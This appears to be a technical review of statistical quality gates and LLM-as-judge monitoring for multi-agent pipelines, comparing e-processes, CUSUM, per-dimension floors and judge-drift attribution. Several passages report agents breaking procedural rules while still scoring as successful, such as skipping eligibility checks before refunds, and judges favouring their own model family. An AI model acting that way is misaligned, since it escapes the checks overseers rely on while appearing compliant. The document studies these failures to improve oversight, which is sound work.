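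If the claim is true whatever the earlier scores were, each bet is fair or unfavorable, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. The chance of *ever* reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a bettor who stopped at 20 would have an average wealth above 1, which is impossible when no bet is favorable. An alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely. The scores must lie between 0 and 1, but they don't have to be independent or normally distributed.

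With λ = 2, a score of 0.55 multiplies the wealth by 1 + 2 × 0.20 = 1.4. Starting from 1, repeated scores of 0.55 produce

1.40, 1.96, 2.74, 3.84, 5.38, 7.53, 10.54, 14.76, 20.66

The alarm sounds on the ninth run. With a stake of 4, it would sound on the sixth, but a single perfect score would permanently reduce the wealth to zero.

The simple version has a serious weakness for long-running pipelines. Every good score shrinks the wealth, and later bad scores have to make up the loss. With λ = 2, twenty scores of 0.85 reduce the wealth to 0.012, and detecting a drop to 0.55 then takes 23 runs.

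*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by restarting the bet whenever the wealth falls below 1, much as CUSUM restarts at zero. Catching the fall to 0.55 still takes nine runs, but an alarm level of 20 now guarantees only that false alarms are at least 20 runs apart on average. To guarantee 1,000 runs, the team has to raise the alarm level to 1,000, and catching the fall then takes 21 runs. The paper also describes a version that limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, but its delay grows with the number of runs before the change.

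### Choosing between the methods

The table shows how many runs each method needs after a fall from 0.85, ignoring noise in the scores. CUSUM uses k = 0.75 and an alarm at 0.30. The e-processes use λ = 2 and an alarm at 20.

| Method | Fall to 0.65 | Fall to 0.55 | Fall to 0.31 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten, floor of 0.75 | 6 | 4 | 2 | Under 57 runs apart on average at a true average of 0.77 |
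| CUSUM | 3 | 2 | 1 | About 130 runs apart at a true average of 0.77, if the spread is known |
| E-process, starting from 1 | 17 | 9 | 5 | At most a 5% chance of ever having one |
| E-process, after 20 good runs | 41 | 23 | 12 | At most a 5% chance of ever having one |
| Restarted e-process | 17 | 9 | 5 | At least 20 runs apart on average |

The e-process guarantees look more useful for deciding when to wake an engineer or withdraw a new release than for deciding when to revert. In the earlier cost example, a false revert loses a saving of $0.02 per run, while a bad report costs $1 or more, so it makes sense for the gate to revert quickly, even if it is often wrong. Waking an engineer or withdrawing a release costs much more than a false revert, so it is worth waiting for stronger evidence.

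An e-process can also require evidence that compound mode's average score is above 0.75 before the system switches to it. The team reverses the bet to 1 + λ(score − 0.75) and switches only when the wealth reaches 20. With λ = 1 and scores of 0.85, this takes 32 shadow runs, or about 46 minutes at a thousand runs a day if every run has a shadow. A mode whose true average is below 0.75 has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however often the system tries.

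Simple thresholds can still work well if a team calibrates them properly. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitored language models as they solved mathematics problems step by step, raising an alarm the first time a checking model's score fell below a threshold. They used labeled solutions to choose the threshold so that only a set share of correct solutions would trigger an alarm at any step. This monitor performed about as well overall as two e-process monitors, catching somewhat fewer wrong solutions but flagging them earlier, about halfway through the solution.

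That test covered single outputs of limited length and a gate may run for months, but the same calibration idea applies. A team could replay past days of acceptable runs through its gate and choose a floor that causes a false revert on at most, say, one day in twenty. This accounts for repeated checks and overlapping windows without a formula, as long as future runs resemble past ones.

### Telling a worse pipeline from a changed judge

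Better statistics can show that scores have fallen but not why. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tries to determine whether the monitored system got worse or the judge changed.

Li's monitor scores every output with a cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In the main setup, it also scores 30% of outputs with a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which costs eight times as much per call. The cheap judge's scores serve as predictions, and the stronger judge's scores correct them. A separate e-process for each combination of topic and criterion tests for a fall of more than 0.05 from the healthy average.

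Li adds an anchor set of 200 items with fixed human ratings to check the strong judge. After every fifth output, the current strong judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor. A second group of e-processes tracks the gap, in both directions, between the judge's scores and the human ratings. Changes in the monitored system can't affect this gap because the anchor items never change.

The monitor then gives one of three verdicts:

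- **None:** neither group of e-processes raises an alarm.
- **Judge:** the anchors raise an alarm, either alone or no later than a set number of outputs after the system alarm. This number is the guard window.
- **System:** the system alarm sounds and the anchors stay quiet through the guard window.

The guard window is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new outputs. This can trigger the system alarm before the anchor scores show that the judge has changed.

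Li tested the monitor on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs drawn from HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant responses, and TL;DR, a set of rated summaries. Any change in a stream came after the first 300 outputs. Li ran each condition 60 times per dataset and set the permitted false-alarm rate to 10% for each group of e-processes.

The first real change replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored up to 0.07 higher on average. The monitor identified the judge as the cause in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR. (A later comparison gives the HelpSteer2 rate as 97%, apparently because it leaves out two alarms that came before the change.) The monitor never identified the system as the cause, partly because the system alarm responds only to falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them.

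In a harder test, Li gave the same judge a stricter prompt, with instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. In half of the 120 runs per dataset, the system became worse at the same time. The table shows how often the monitor attributed the change to the judge.

| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 outputs | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
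| 150 outputs | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 outputs | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The result is good, but Li counts "judge" as correct even when the system also became worse, as it did in 53 of the 110 correct verdicts on HelpSteer2. Li does this because nobody can trust the system alarm until the judge is recalibrated. A team that reads "judge" as "the system is fine" would have missed the decline in all 53 runs.

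There must also be enough anchors, and they must be rescored often enough. When Li used 50 anchors and rescored one every 20 outputs, the monitor wrongly attributed an artificial change in the judge to the system in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs. With 200 anchors and one rescored every five outputs, it made no such errors. It was less reliable at detecting real declines in the system, catching 41 of 60 on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR.

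### Costs and delays

Li's main setup costs about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score everything, or 0.68 to 0.71 times on HelpSteer2 with the longest guard window. A cheaper setup costs 0.21 times as much but misses most declines in the system's quality. These figures cover only judge calls. If an expert needed an hour to rate each due diligence report, rating 200 anchors would take 200 hours, which could easily cost more than years of judge calls.

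Attribution is also much slower than the gate. On HelpSteer2, detecting the stricter prompt with the anchors took a median of 370 outputs, and detecting the new model took 498. At a thousand runs a day, that is about 9 and 12 hours, while a ten-run window can trigger a revert within minutes. A team could let the gate revert first and use the anchors later to decide whether to repair the pipeline or recalibrate the judge.

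### The rolling z-test and the plain floor

Li also tested a rolling z-test on the same anchor scores. A z-test divides a difference by its standard error. This one ran after every new anchor score and raised an alarm if chance alone would produce a result that extreme less than 5% of the time. Among streams with no drift, it raised false alarms on 75% of those from HelpSteer2 and 67% of those from TL;DR, compared with 3% of each for the e-process.

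Page–Hinkley, a variant of CUSUM, also had few false alarms (8% and 3%) after Li calibrated it on 60 drift-free streams. But it detected the more lenient judge in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of TL;DR runs.

The 75% figure applies to the rolling z-test, which Li calls the industry default, and not to the Agent Capsules gate. The z-test flags any unusual change from a baseline, so it raises false alarms however good the system is. A fixed floor triggers only when the mean is below 0.75, so its false alarms depend on how far the pipeline's true average is above that floor. With a standard deviation of 0.068, a pipeline with a true average of 0.85 would almost never revert falsely, while one at 0.77 would probably do so within 100 runs. Repeated checking is a problem for both rules, but their error rates can be very different.

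### What fixed anchors can miss

A "system" verdict means only that no change in the judge showed up on the anchors. A harder mix of companies would produce the same verdict as a broken search tool. Anchors also cannot reveal the drift that *PromptOps* describes, because the judge may still rate old items accurately while misjudging new ones. Li recommends refreshing the human ratings periodically as standards change, and adding new kinds of tasks at the same time seems wise.

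A judge's scores may shift by a different amount on the anchors than on live outputs. When Zhang and Yang compared two versions of Gemma, the new one was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on their anchors but only 0.11 on the larger pool. Li's e-processes track the average gap, so they could miss a judge that has started giving almost everything the same score, if that score is close to the old average.

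### Separate windows for different tasks

A serious decline in quality on one type of task may barely change the overall average. Suppose 10% of due diligence reports concern banks, and their average score falls from 0.85 to 0.55 while the rest stay at 0.85. The overall average falls only to 0.82, which would still pass a floor of 0.80.

Li found the same problem in a simulated decline in the helpfulness of creative writing. When the decline was mild, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when the strong judge scored 30% of outputs. Separate monitors for each topic detected it in about half of runs when the strong judge scored 20% of outputs and in 73% when it scored 30%.

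Separate monitoring takes longer because each type of task has fewer scores. A ten-run window for banks takes about 100 pipeline runs to fill. Running more monitors also raises the chance of a false alarm. To keep the overall chance at 5% with six types of company, a team can raise the e-process alarm threshold from 20 to 120. With λ = 2 and starting wealth of 1, detecting a fall to 0.55 then takes 15 bank reports (about 150 pipeline runs) instead of nine. For a pipeline that runs a thousand times a day, that is under four hours, which seems a reasonable delay for catching a decline that the overall average would hide.

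## What a pass says about safety

Ray presents the quality gate as the way to decide when merging agents is safe. "Safe" could mean that compound mode's report is as good as the one fine mode would have produced. It could mean that the report is good enough for its purpose, regardless of how it compares with fine mode's. Or it could mean that the report is unlikely to harm anyone, such as the buyer who relies on it or the company it describes.

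Whether merging preserves quality, whether the reports are good enough, and whether they are safe are separate questions. If both modes write equally shallow reports, merging loses nothing, but the reports aren't good enough. If the score drops from 0.90 to 0.78, merging has lost quality, but the buyer may not need more than 0.78. And an excellent report can do harm if it repeats an unproven fraud allegation against a director or quotes a confidential file that belongs to another client.

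The Agent Capsules gate addresses only the first two meanings. The floor directly tests whether outputs are good enough, but only loosely tests whether merging loses quality. In both cases, the judge scores quality on factual completeness, reasoning depth and coherence, none of which measures harm. The fraud allegation might even raise the completeness score, and readers may be more likely to believe a false claim in a coherent report.

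A team can change what the gate measures, because the controller works with any evaluator. Agent Capsules includes two besides the LLM judge, one that checks for required fields and one that measures variation between runs. A team could write another that scores harm, but if that score is averaged with everything else, good writing can make up for harmful content.

### How an average hides a bad report

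Suppose nine reports score 0.85 and one scores 0, perhaps because it describes the wrong company. The mean is 0.765, which passes. If every tenth report fails like this, every ten-run window has the same mean and the gate never reverts. At a thousand runs a day, the pipeline would deliver 100 worthless reports.

The better the other reports are, the more failures the mean can absorb. If the good reports score 0.95, two zeros in ten still give a mean of 0.76. For scores between 0 and 1, a mean of at least m guarantees only that the share of scores at or below c is no more than

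(1 − m)/(1 − c)

With a floor of 0.75 on the mean score, a pipeline could pass with up to a quarter of its reports scoring 0, or up to half scoring 0.5. Few pipelines are that uneven, but the mean alone can't rule out such a distribution.

The same thing can happen within a single report. If the judge's three criteria count equally, a well-argued report based on bad facts could get 0.3 for facts and 1.0 for both depth and coherence, which averages to 0.767 and passes. Ray doesn't say how the judge weights the criteria, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

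A rule is compensatory if a strong result can make up for a weak one. A rolling mean lets good reports compensate for bad ones, and a combined score lets one quality compensate for another. This can be reasonable, since an investor who uses a thousand reports to make a shortlist may care mainly about their average quality. But a buyer who acquires a company because of one bad report gets no benefit from the good reports on other companies. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) similarly criticizes existing frameworks for evaluating agents because they treat every metric as compensatory, so an agent can break a policy and still be counted as a success.

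### Counting passes instead of averaging scores

A gate can instead count how many outputs pass. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a release gate for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. A judge scores how well the documents support each answer, and the gate measures the share of answers that reach a threshold, not their average score. In the example above, 90% of the reports reach 0.75, so a team that required 95% would block the release.

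The drawback is that a near miss of 0.74 counts the same as a score of 0. In a ten-run window, the share also moves in steps of 10 percentage points, so a live gate would need a much longer window to enforce a limit such as 95%.

AGO also estimates the probability that a new version's pass rate is more than three percentage points below the old one's. A consulting firm uses AGO with its clients, but their data is private, so the researchers tested this part on simulated results. When the true pass rate had fallen by five points, AGO approved 22% to 35% of the worse versions, depending on the number of test cases, while a simple comparison of the observed rates approved 29% to 42%. However, AGO held back or blocked 24% to 49% of versions that had not changed, compared with 18% to 44% for the simple comparison.

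AGO did better than the simple rule only when the threshold for human review was strict. With a looser threshold, it approved 30% to 44% of the worse versions, which was no improvement. Counting passes prevents good reports from offsetting bad ones, but the gate can still miss a small decline.

### A floor on every dimension

In *MERCI Cards*, Komarla and Szymanski (2026) propose requiring a system to reach a minimum score on each dimension as well as on average. They applied the idea to Redo.io, a nonprofit whose system drafts reports on racial disparities in sentencing for California court filings. A judge scored 30 reports on nine dimensions, 15 times each, and the overall average was 0.92. But the reports averaged only 0.74 for comparing statistical methods and 0.75 for stating the limits of the data, so a floor of 0.80 on every dimension would have stopped the release.

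The team had set no floors in advance, so this is a retrospective calculation. The team decided to keep improving the system, partly because of the two weak dimensions and partly because the three expert reviewers disagreed so much. A floor on a dimension is only as reliable as the judge's scores for it, and the experts gave an average of 0.96 for stating the limits of the data, where the judge gave 0.75. But the experts' agreement was close to chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08), so their scores can't show whether the judge was too harsh.

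More floors also mean more false refusals. If a system is adequate on nine dimensions, and each score has an independent 5% chance of falling below its floor through noise, the system will wrongly fail the gate 37% of the time.

These floors apply to averages over all the reports, so good reports can still offset a bad one. If nine reports score 0.85 on every dimension and a tenth scores 0 on all of them, each dimension still averages 0.765. A team that wants to keep high scores from offsetting low ones, across both dimensions and reports, has to apply the floors to each report.

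Maiorano's release gate, which also requires every dimension to pass, ran on a working system of eight agents. The two builds it rejected had completed 100% of their tasks and passed 97% of safety tests, but cited sources in only half of the answers that needed them. The four dimensions measured in percentages averaged 87%, so a floor of 0.75 on the average would have let both builds through.

This is the best evidence here that, in a real system, separate floors can catch a fault that an average would hide. The evidence is limited because both rejections came from the same kind of fault, in the first two of 38 runs. Maiorano also defines a severe failure by the gate's own thresholds rather than by harm to users.

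### Automatic failure for critical faults

Some faults are serious enough that a system should fail regardless of its strengths. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tests AI systems that support family caregivers. A system fails automatically if it misses an explicit statement of suicidal intent, gives medical advice, provides harmful information or encourages emotional dependence.

Madad ran four models through 17 scripted conversations each. DeepSeek Chat v3 had the highest overall score, 75.9%, but scored 27.3% on safety. Its overall score would have passed a floor of 0.75 on a 0 to 1 scale. Safety made up 20% of the total, so even a safety score of 0 would have lowered the overall score only to about 70%.

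The test used real models, but Madad had not yet checked the judge's scores against human ratings. The averages also seem to leave out the automatic failures. Each failure should set all of a conversation's scores to 0, yet DeepSeek averaged 91.7% on the dimension for cultural fit and practical support, which is possible only with at most one zero in 17 conversations. The results therefore illustrate why such a rule is needed better than they test how well it works.

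AGO has a similar list of critical faults, including leaks of personal data and missing source documents. A single fault blocks the whole release, which makes sense for a test set of a few hundred cases. In a pipeline that runs a thousand times a day, a check that wrongly flags 0.1% of good reports would cause at least one false block on 63% of days. A live gate should probably hold back only the flagged report. In either case, the list protects only against faults that someone thought to include.

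### A geometric mean with hard blocks

A geometric mean multiplies n scores and takes the nth root, which gives low scores more influence than an arithmetic mean does. The report with scores of 0.3, 1.0 and 1.0 gets 0.669 instead of its arithmetic mean of 0.767, and fails. High scores can still offset a low one, since scores of 0.45, 1.0 and 1.0 would give 0.766 and pass.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) uses this kind of mean in a readiness score called PAI. The score combines an agent's behavior in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance evidence and the organization's controls. If the agent has a critical fault, a hard block caps its score below the level needed for release.

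Bousetouane tested PAI on twelve configurations of healthcare and finance agents, using one set of test turns to calculate the score and another to decide whether each configuration passed. The paper reports an AUC of 0.98 for PAI and 0.94 for an ordinary mean. The AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen failing configuration scores lower than a randomly chosen passing one, with ties counting as half.

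The published scores don't support this difference. Recalculating from them gives 0.97 for the ordinary mean. With only 32 pairs, the gap between 0.97 and 0.98 is half a pair. The hard block didn't change any score, because all six blocked configurations were already below the cap.

One configuration failed despite a PAI of 80. It scored at least 92 on three dimensions but only 52 on behavior. Every failing configuration scored 52 or less on behavior, and every passing one scored 96 or more, so a floor on behavior alone would have sorted all twelve correctly. The paper reports an AUC of 0.80 for behavior alone, but its published scores yield an AUC of 1. Twelve configurations are too few to prove much, but the result favors separate floors for each dimension over a more sophisticated average.

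### Comparing the rules

The table shows the results of applying the rules to the two examples, assuming the report with a score of 0 gets 0 on every dimension and the other nine get 0.85 on each.

| Rule | Nine reports at 0.85, one at 0 | One report at 0.3, 1.0 and 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 0.75 | Pass (0.765) | Pass (0.767) |
| At least 95% of reports score 0.75 or more | Refuse (90%) | Counts as a pass (0.767) |
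| Average of at least 0.75 on every dimension | Pass (0.765 on each) | Refuse (0.3 for facts) |
| Geometric mean of at least 0.75 | Refuse (0) | Refuse (0.669) |
| Automatic failure | Refuse if the fault is on the list | Refuse if the fault is on the list |

Gating on the geometric mean blocks both cases, but it would pass nine reports scoring 0.85 and one scoring 0.3, which have a mean of 0.766. For due diligence, it seems better to hold back any report with a critical fault, require a minimum factual score on every report, and keep the rolling mean to detect gradual declines. This requires judging every report and will send some good ones to the fallback.

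### Why step scores cannot be multiplied

A gate can score only the final output, or it can score each step's output before the next step uses it. Agent Capsules falls between the two because it scores each group of agents separately.

Small failure rates add up over several steps. If each of five steps succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, all five succeed in about 77% of runs (0.95⁵). For all five to succeed in 95% of runs, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

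Judge scores can't be combined by multiplying them, because they are not probabilities. Five scores of 0.95 multiply to 0.77, but a judge that scored every step 0.10 lower would give the same work 0.85⁵, or 0.44.

Even true success rates can be multiplied together only if the steps fail independently. All five steps could succeed in as many as 95% of runs if the same difficult companies cause the failures at every step, or in only 75% if no two steps ever fail in the same run.

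The quality of the final report also depends on how later steps handle an error. An analysis agent might notice that a revenue figure is in the wrong currency and correct it. A synthesis agent might hide a gap by writing a smooth paragraph about a company's finances that never mentions its debt. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the effects of an early error can spread through later steps, which makes the error's origin hard to identify.

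Ray's example sets a floor of 0.65 for information gathering and 0.85 for synthesis, which relies on later steps to make up for weak early ones. In the due diligence pipeline, the synthesis agent has no tools, so it can't look up a missing fact, though it can leave out a doubtful one. A low floor for research therefore seems risky.

Merging also removes opportunities to check the work. When five agents run one after another in separate calls, a program can inspect the work at four points before the final output, none of which exist in a single merged call.

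### Judging the steps or the final answer

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated customer support desk. The agent was supposed to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and check eligibility before issuing a refund or escalating the case. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, each made by inserting one fault into a correct run. In 200 of the faulty runs, the fault left the final reply unchanged. For example, the agent might issue a refund without checking eligibility but still send the same reply.

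A judge given only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these 200 faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because the requests and replies were identical. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

The step judge was much worse at checking the reply. In another 50 runs, Mohammadi used one of four wordings to add an invented promise or claim to the reply, such as a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription. The judge caught one wording every time but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. A judge that reads the steps therefore does not replace a separate check of the final output.

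Step judging also did less well when a model ran the support desk itself. Fixed rules and an outcome check identified 13 of 60 runs as faulty, and all 13 had stopped too early. The step judge flagged six of them. The reply-only judge flagged 11, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the rules had passed. Mohammadi's judge was fairly small, at 14 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better. Even so, the perfect result on inserted faults probably overstates how well step judging would work in practice.

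An agent can also break rules and still get the right result, which *Beyond Task Completion* calls "corrupt success". *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for such violations in runs with a perfect outcome score on τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark. In 128 of 140 runs by Claude, the agent broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. This is a minor violation, so we can infer little about harm from the number, but it shows how much an outcome score can miss. In Maiorano's study, too, the judge could not detect slow responses or requests sent to the wrong agent, because neither fault was visible in the text.

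Judging every step can cost more than the merge saves. Five judge calls at $0.014 each cost $0.07 per run, while the merge in the earlier cost example saves $0.02. Checking steps with ordinary code is much cheaper when the procedure is clear. Mohammadi's rules caught every refund issued without an eligibility check and raised no false alarms on correct runs. But they missed every invented promise, so they work best alongside a judge.

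### Finding the faulty step

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes three basic ways to use a judge to find which step caused the final output to fail: showing it the whole run at once, going through the run step by step, or repeatedly halving the search range.

LLM judges often fail to identify the step where an agent's run went wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gave three models 311 runs of an agent playing a text game, each with 30 steps and one inserted error. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 identified the exact step in 56% to 59% of runs, while a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. *FALAT* (2026) reports lower figures on another benchmark. The best model working alone found the exact step in 38.8% of algorithm-generated runs and 18.9% of hand-crafted ones. A method that followed the dependencies between steps raised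 these figures to 46.0% and 29.1%.

Higher scores can be misleading. Xu and Gao trained two smaller models on the text game runs, and the models found the inserted error in at least 99.7% of cases. The models had learned to rely on the point where the agent's written reasoning stopped, which was nearly always where the error was. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after that point, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

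Inserted errors may also be easier to recognize than natural ones. On a second benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a simple classifier that read one turn at a time each found 50.3% of the errors overall. But on agents' own failures, the classifier found 20.0% and GPT-4.1 found 54.5%. A team should therefore test any such tool on its own pipeline's real failures. At this accuracy, a judge can help an engineer decide where to look first, but a program that reran only the step the judge identified would often rerun the wrong one.

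### Actions that need a check before they run

The due diligence pipeline mostly reads and writes text, so a gate can hold back a bad report before it does any damage. But if an agent can also email the target company, buy records or issue refunds, the harm occurs when the tool runs. Blocking the final report won't undo it, and a gate that uses a rolling mean reacts even later.

Such actions need a check between the agent's request and the action. The refund tool in Mohammadi's simulation works even if the agent has skipped the eligibility check, as a real payment system might. A short program could refuse the refund unless the log contains a successful eligibility check for that order and the amount matches. If the decision requires judgment, a person could approve it.

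Shadow evaluation creates another risk because the tools that agents call may still have real effects. If fine mode repeats a task that issues a refund, the customer could be refunded twice. A team should give shadow runs dummy versions of these tools and compare the actions that the two modes request.

It may be simpler to keep any agent that takes such actions out of merged calls. In Agent Capsules, a team can do this by putting the agent in its own group.

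## Treating the judge's score as ground truth

A gate turns a judge's score into permission by means of a short argument:

1. The judge gave this output a high score.
2. Outputs with high scores are good.
3. So the system may use this output.

Anyone can check the first premise against the log. The second is about a particular judge, kind of task and way of producing outputs, so it may hold in one setting and fail in another.

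Suppose a judge gives high scores to 90% of good reports and 20% of bad ones. If fine mode produces 900 good reports and 100 bad ones, 830 get high scores, and 20 of those (2.4%) are bad. If merging raises the number of bad reports to 400 out of 1,000, 620 get high scores, and 80 of those (12.9%) are bad. The judge's error rates haven't changed, but a high-scoring report is now more than five times as likely to be bad. A team that has checked the second premise on fine-mode reports still has to check it on compound ones.

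A judge can also be badly wrong about a single output. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a program that kept allocating memory in a fast loop and never released it, so it would crash under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, but a human expert gave it 1. If the 1 to 5 scale is converted to 0 to 1, the expert's score becomes 0 and the judge's becomes 0.75, so the program would just have met a floor of 0.75.

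### An oracle made from the judge's scores

Ray's central claim about the Agent Capsules controller is that its choices are "oracle-equivalent", meaning that they matched an oracle's choices in every case measured. The oracle is an imaginary controller that is given each mode's results for every model and group in advance and always picks the better mode. But those results are the judge's scores, which the real controller also uses.

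The invented figures below show why agreement with such an oracle is not evidence that the judge is accurate. Each pair lists fine mode first and compound mode second. The controller chooses compound mode if the judge scores it 0.75 or higher.

| Group | Human rating | Judge score | Controller | Oracle using judge scores | Oracle using human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.85, 0.60 | 0.74, 0.80 | Compound | Compound | Fine |
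| Analysis | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.78, 0.70 | Fine | Fine | Compound |
| Synthesis | 0.80, 0.82 | 0.79, 0.81 | Compound | Compound | Compound |

The controller matches the first oracle three times out of three and the second only once.

The claim has some content because the oracle compares two modes, while the controller compares one mode with a fixed floor, so the two could have disagreed. If they never did, the floor of 0.75 was a good substitute for comparing the modes directly on this pipeline, judging by the judge's scores. However, the table of scores behind the claim lists only compound modes, so it doesn't show that fine mode scored lower wherever the controller chose compound.

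The claim is also more accurate for the quality gate than for the whole controller. Ray counts all three GPT-4o-mini groups as correctly sent to compound mode. But the research group's average composition score was below the 0.18 that even the aggressive preset requires, so the controller would normally have kept that group in fine mode.

Ray supports the claim with a second measure, the share of required fields that each output contains. A program can count these without a judge, so the count could reveal a missing section that the judge overlooked. For example, merging cut the share for Haiku's research group from 1.000 to 0.604. But a field with an invented revenue figure counts as much as a field with the right one. Fine mode also always scores 1.000 because each agent writes its own section, so compound mode can at best tie.

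The published comparison covers only seven of the 15 combinations of model and group. It omits Sonnet's research group, the only multi-agent group that may have passed the judge's floor in a merged call. Four of the field counts are identical to judge scores, so it is doubtful that the second measure is independent.

### Judges that favor their own family

Ray has Claude Opus judge the Anthropic models and GPT-4o judge those from OpenAI and Google. He writes that this avoids self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs. The setup seems more likely to cause self-preference, because Opus judges two other Claude models and GPT-4o judges GPT-4o-mini and itself. In the main comparison, only Gemini is judged by another company's model.

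Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that scores its own answers highly may simply write better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments that stand in for true quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human ratings for the same purpose. In simplified form, their model is

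judge's score = a + b × human score + g (for its own output) + f (for another output from its family)

Here a reflects the judge's general leniency and b reflects how closely it follows human ratings. With these accounted for, g measures self-preference and f measures family preference. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then judged the answers. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own outputs, and the Claude and GPT judges also favored other models from their families. Llama 3 8B was harsher on its own answers. Self-preference added roughly 0.02 to the score, on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1.

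Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open-weight models in 9,312 pairwise judgments. No judge saw its own answers, but each saw answers from other models in its family. The researchers compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Answers from the Yi family, for example, got 49.7% of the Yi judge's support and an average of 42.1% from the other three judges. All four families did better with the judge from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

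The more obvious method, comparing how one judge treats different families, misleadingly showed a 16-point bias for Qwen and none for Yi, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. With the corrected method, both had a 7.6-point advantage. Controlling for human verdicts, on the subset that had them, did not shrink the effect. Familiarity may partly explain it, since text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

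For Agent Capsules, much of this bias should cancel when the same model writes both the fine and the compound output, but it doesn't cancel when a score is compared with a fixed floor. If Opus adds 0.02 to every Claude report, a pipeline that should score 0.74 gets 0.76 and passes. The models in these two studies are older than Opus 4.6, so its bias could be smaller or larger.

A team can check whether judges favor their own model family by having one judge from each family score the same reports from both. Suppose GPT-4o scores GPT-4o-mini's reports 0.17 higher than Opus does, but scores Sonnet's reports only 0.13 higher. If GPT-4o were simply more lenient overall, the two gaps would be equal, so the 0.04 difference suggests that at least one judge favors its own family.

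### Length, tone and authority

Length bias matters for this gate because merging tends to shorten reports. If the judge favors longer reports, a merge that removed only repetition would lower the score, and an instruction to write more would raise it.

Recent measurements of length bias differ. All 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* had a length bias below 0.011, though the study used only one judging prompt and one way of varying length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which the longer answer contained filler. On a measure where 0 means no preference, three judges clearly favored the longer answer (0.24 to 0.44), GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04) and Claude leaned toward the shorter one (−0.12). When the shorter answer was incomplete, every judge usually preferred the longer one, which was the correct choice.

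Longer answers can also be better. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that judges scored longer answers higher, but the link nearly disappeared once the analysis included human ratings.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested two older LLM judges and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The order of the answers hardly affected the newer judges, but padding the better answer still biased all five. The paper counts a judge as biased if it has at least five wrong reactions per 100 prompts beyond chance. Most of these reactions presumably went against the padded answer, so current judges may penalize padding more than they reward it. Emotional tone and signs of authority, such as an invented citation, also still affected their judgments.

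These were mostly pairwise tests, which don't show how far an absolute score would move. A team can measure this for its own judge by adding a few hundred words of filler to some saved reports and scoring them again.

### When the judge and the worker make the same mistake

A judge that is too lenient on everything still ranks reports correctly. Errors that the judge shares with the working model do more damage, because the judge misses the mistakes that the working model tends to make. If both models learned the same outdated fact about who owns a company, the judge won't flag it in the report.

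*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Models agreed more often if they came from the same developer or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, so a strong judge from another company is not necessarily independent.

Different judges also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared ordinary LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. This may be due to shared training, or possibly to disagreement among human raters, in which case some of the "errors" may be doubtful labels.

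A second judge adds less when it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose each judge misses 20 out of 100 bad reports, and the gate blocks a report if either judge fails it. If their errors are independent, four bad reports get past both. If the second judge misses 18 of the same 20 reports as the first, all 18 get through.

Giving the judge better information may help more than adding another judge. In the physics marking study, the judge made much smaller errors when it had a correct solution. For due diligence, the equivalent would be to give the judge the company's filings and have it check each figure against them.

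### Choosing prompts and modes by score

Many teams also use judge scores to choose between prompts or modes. This favors whatever raises the score, including the judge's mistakes.

Noise alone can make a variant look better than it is. Suppose a team tries five equally good prompts, with seven runs each and a standard deviation of 0.068. Each average has a standard error of 0.026, and the highest of the five will be about 0.030 too high on average. That is as large as the smallest difference Ray treats as real for Opus.

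More runs reduce random error in the judge's scores but don't remove bias. Suppose prompt A's reports are worth 0.80, and the judge scores them correctly. Prompt B's reports are worth 0.74, but the judge is biased toward their style and gives them 0.82. The team picks B, and further runs make the team more confident in the wrong choice.

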